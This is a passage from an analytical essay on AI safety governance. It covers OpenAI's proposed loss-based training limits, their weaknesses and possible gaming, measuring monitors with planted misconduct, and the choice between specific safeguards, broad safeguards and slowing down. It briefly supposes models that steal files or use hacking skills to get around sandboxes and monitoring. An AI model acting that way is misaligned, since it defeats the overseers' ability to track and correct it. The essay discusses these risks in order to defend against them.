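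Designers can prepare for this decline even though they can't predict its date. They can regularly plant known examples of misconduct, measure what share the monitor catches, and decide in advance how low that share can fall before they stop relying on the monitor. They can also rely more on checks of what the model does, such as which files it opens and what it sends over the network, because a model that steals a file has to copy it, even if it doesn't need to write out a plan.

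### A shared limit on loss

In his November 2026 essay, Pachocki proposes a way to prepare for abilities that nobody can name. Developers forecast loss better than any other quantity, and OpenAI's models gained major new abilities as it fell. He suggests that developers agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass it until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set the next limit in the same way. He also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to test them.

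He considers this urgent because he thinks AI research could advance suddenly from 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve fast enough to keep up. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September.

OpenAI published the proposal with four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges:

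- Companies use different training data and different test data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements outside pretraining, such as written reasoning.
- Nobody knows how low it can go, and near the floor a small fall may mean a large gain in intelligence.

Companies can partly solve the problem of comparison. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who reported a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test data. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's. For companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte, which is

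$$\frac{L}{B \ln 2}$$

where *L* is the loss per token in natural logarithms and *B* is the average number of bytes of text in a token. When a change of tokenizer raises a model's loss from 0.91 to 1.01 only because each token covers more text, say 4.44 bytes instead of 4, the score stays at 0.328 bits per byte. This corrects for the tokenizer but not for the data. A model that has seen a lot of program code will do better on a test made of code, even if it is no more capable in other subjects.

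A more serious problem is that the limit doesn't cover later training. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2, because that progress came from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover later training, but developers would again have to decide which abilities to measure.

Andrew O'Shei, an independent blogger, doubts that the limits should depend on loss. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) agrees that developers should have to show they can control a model before they train a more powerful one. But he points out that no one can tell from loss what an agent will do with access to a company's systems, and wants the limits to depend on tests of tasks, permissions and safe behaviour in isolated environments. These tests would be more directly related to the harm, but someone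 would have to think of each one first, which is the problem Pachocki is trying to avoid.

Lower loss doesn't always mean a better model, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) examines models that learn to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The model with the lower loss was sometimes less accurate, mainly when the test data differed from the training data. A toy task can't show how often this happens with large models. The problem may matter little when losses differ as much as they do between generations of OpenAI's models, but it would matter more if a company were disputing whether it had passed a limit by 0.01.

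An agreement would also change companies' incentives. Companies now want a low loss because it means a better model. Under a limit, a company that wanted to keep training might want its published loss to look high, and could raise it by leaving out training data that resembles the shared test. Outsiders would need access to the model and its training records to detect this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they can't yet verify even the figures OpenAI already publishes.

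Supporters reply that the alternatives are worse. Limits on computing power, for example, don't account for efficiency gains, whereas loss reflects them. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric to track and set limits around. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes her comment in his newsletter, thezvi, thinks loss figures would be useful even if outsiders could compare only models from the same company. That seems right for transparency, since a sudden fall in loss would be a reason to test more widely, but a binding limit needs more precision than a warning does.

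The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters account relayed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman later said they want the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. That is a better basis than loss alone, because being unable to monitor a model is what would make further progress dangerous. But they left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

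### Specific safeguards, broad safeguards or a slower pace

A developer must divide limited money and staff among preparing for specific predicted features or abilities, preparing for many possible ones, and slowing down.

Specific preparation protects much better than general caution when the prediction is right. A developer who expects models to help people make biological weapons can train filters on such requests, hire biologists to try to get past them, and measure how often the filters fail. But if the prediction is wrong, most of that work is wasted, and passing so many tests may leave the developer more confident than before.

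Broad preparation, such as restricting access and recording actions, is useful against dangers that nobody predicted. It is usually weaker against any particular one. Suppose a specific safeguard stops 95% of harm if the forecast is right and none if it is wrong, while a broad one stops 70% either way. A developer who can afford only one should choose the specific safeguard if the forecast's chance of being right is above

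$$\frac{0.70}{0.95} \approx 74\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why forecasts that are better than chance may still not be reliable enough to bet everything on. Forecasts of ability in cybersecurity or biology were probably reliable enough by 2026, since models already had much of that ability, but a forecast of a model's internal mechanism seldom would be.

Broad measures, such as blocking an agent from reaching the internet or installing programs, make it less useful, so customers and staff will press for exceptions. Because these measures all run on software, one ability can also defeat several of them at once. OpenAI warns that a model with advanced hacking skills and enough autonomy to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

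Slowing down is the only one of these strategies that also gives people time to deal with a danger they haven't thought of. According to People Matters, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. So companies can slow down, at least for short periods.

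A pause does little good if nobody uses it to learn something. Some problems may also appear only in more capable models, and researchers couldn't solve those by studying current models for longer. Anthropic's worry about competitors applies to a company that stops alone, but much less to an agreement that others join and outsiders can check. The case for slowing down is strongest when a developer can name what it is waiting for, such as a monitor that catches a stated share of planted misconduct in its current models.

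In practice, developers combine the three. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear power use. The company concedes that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those industries do, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

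Approving training in short stages would make the task easier, because each argument would have to cover only a small increase in ability. At the doubling times in the table, two weeks of steady progress would add about 8% to 12%, compared with 180% to 310% over six months. A sudden change could still happen within a stage, but the developer would find out sooner and have less to undo.
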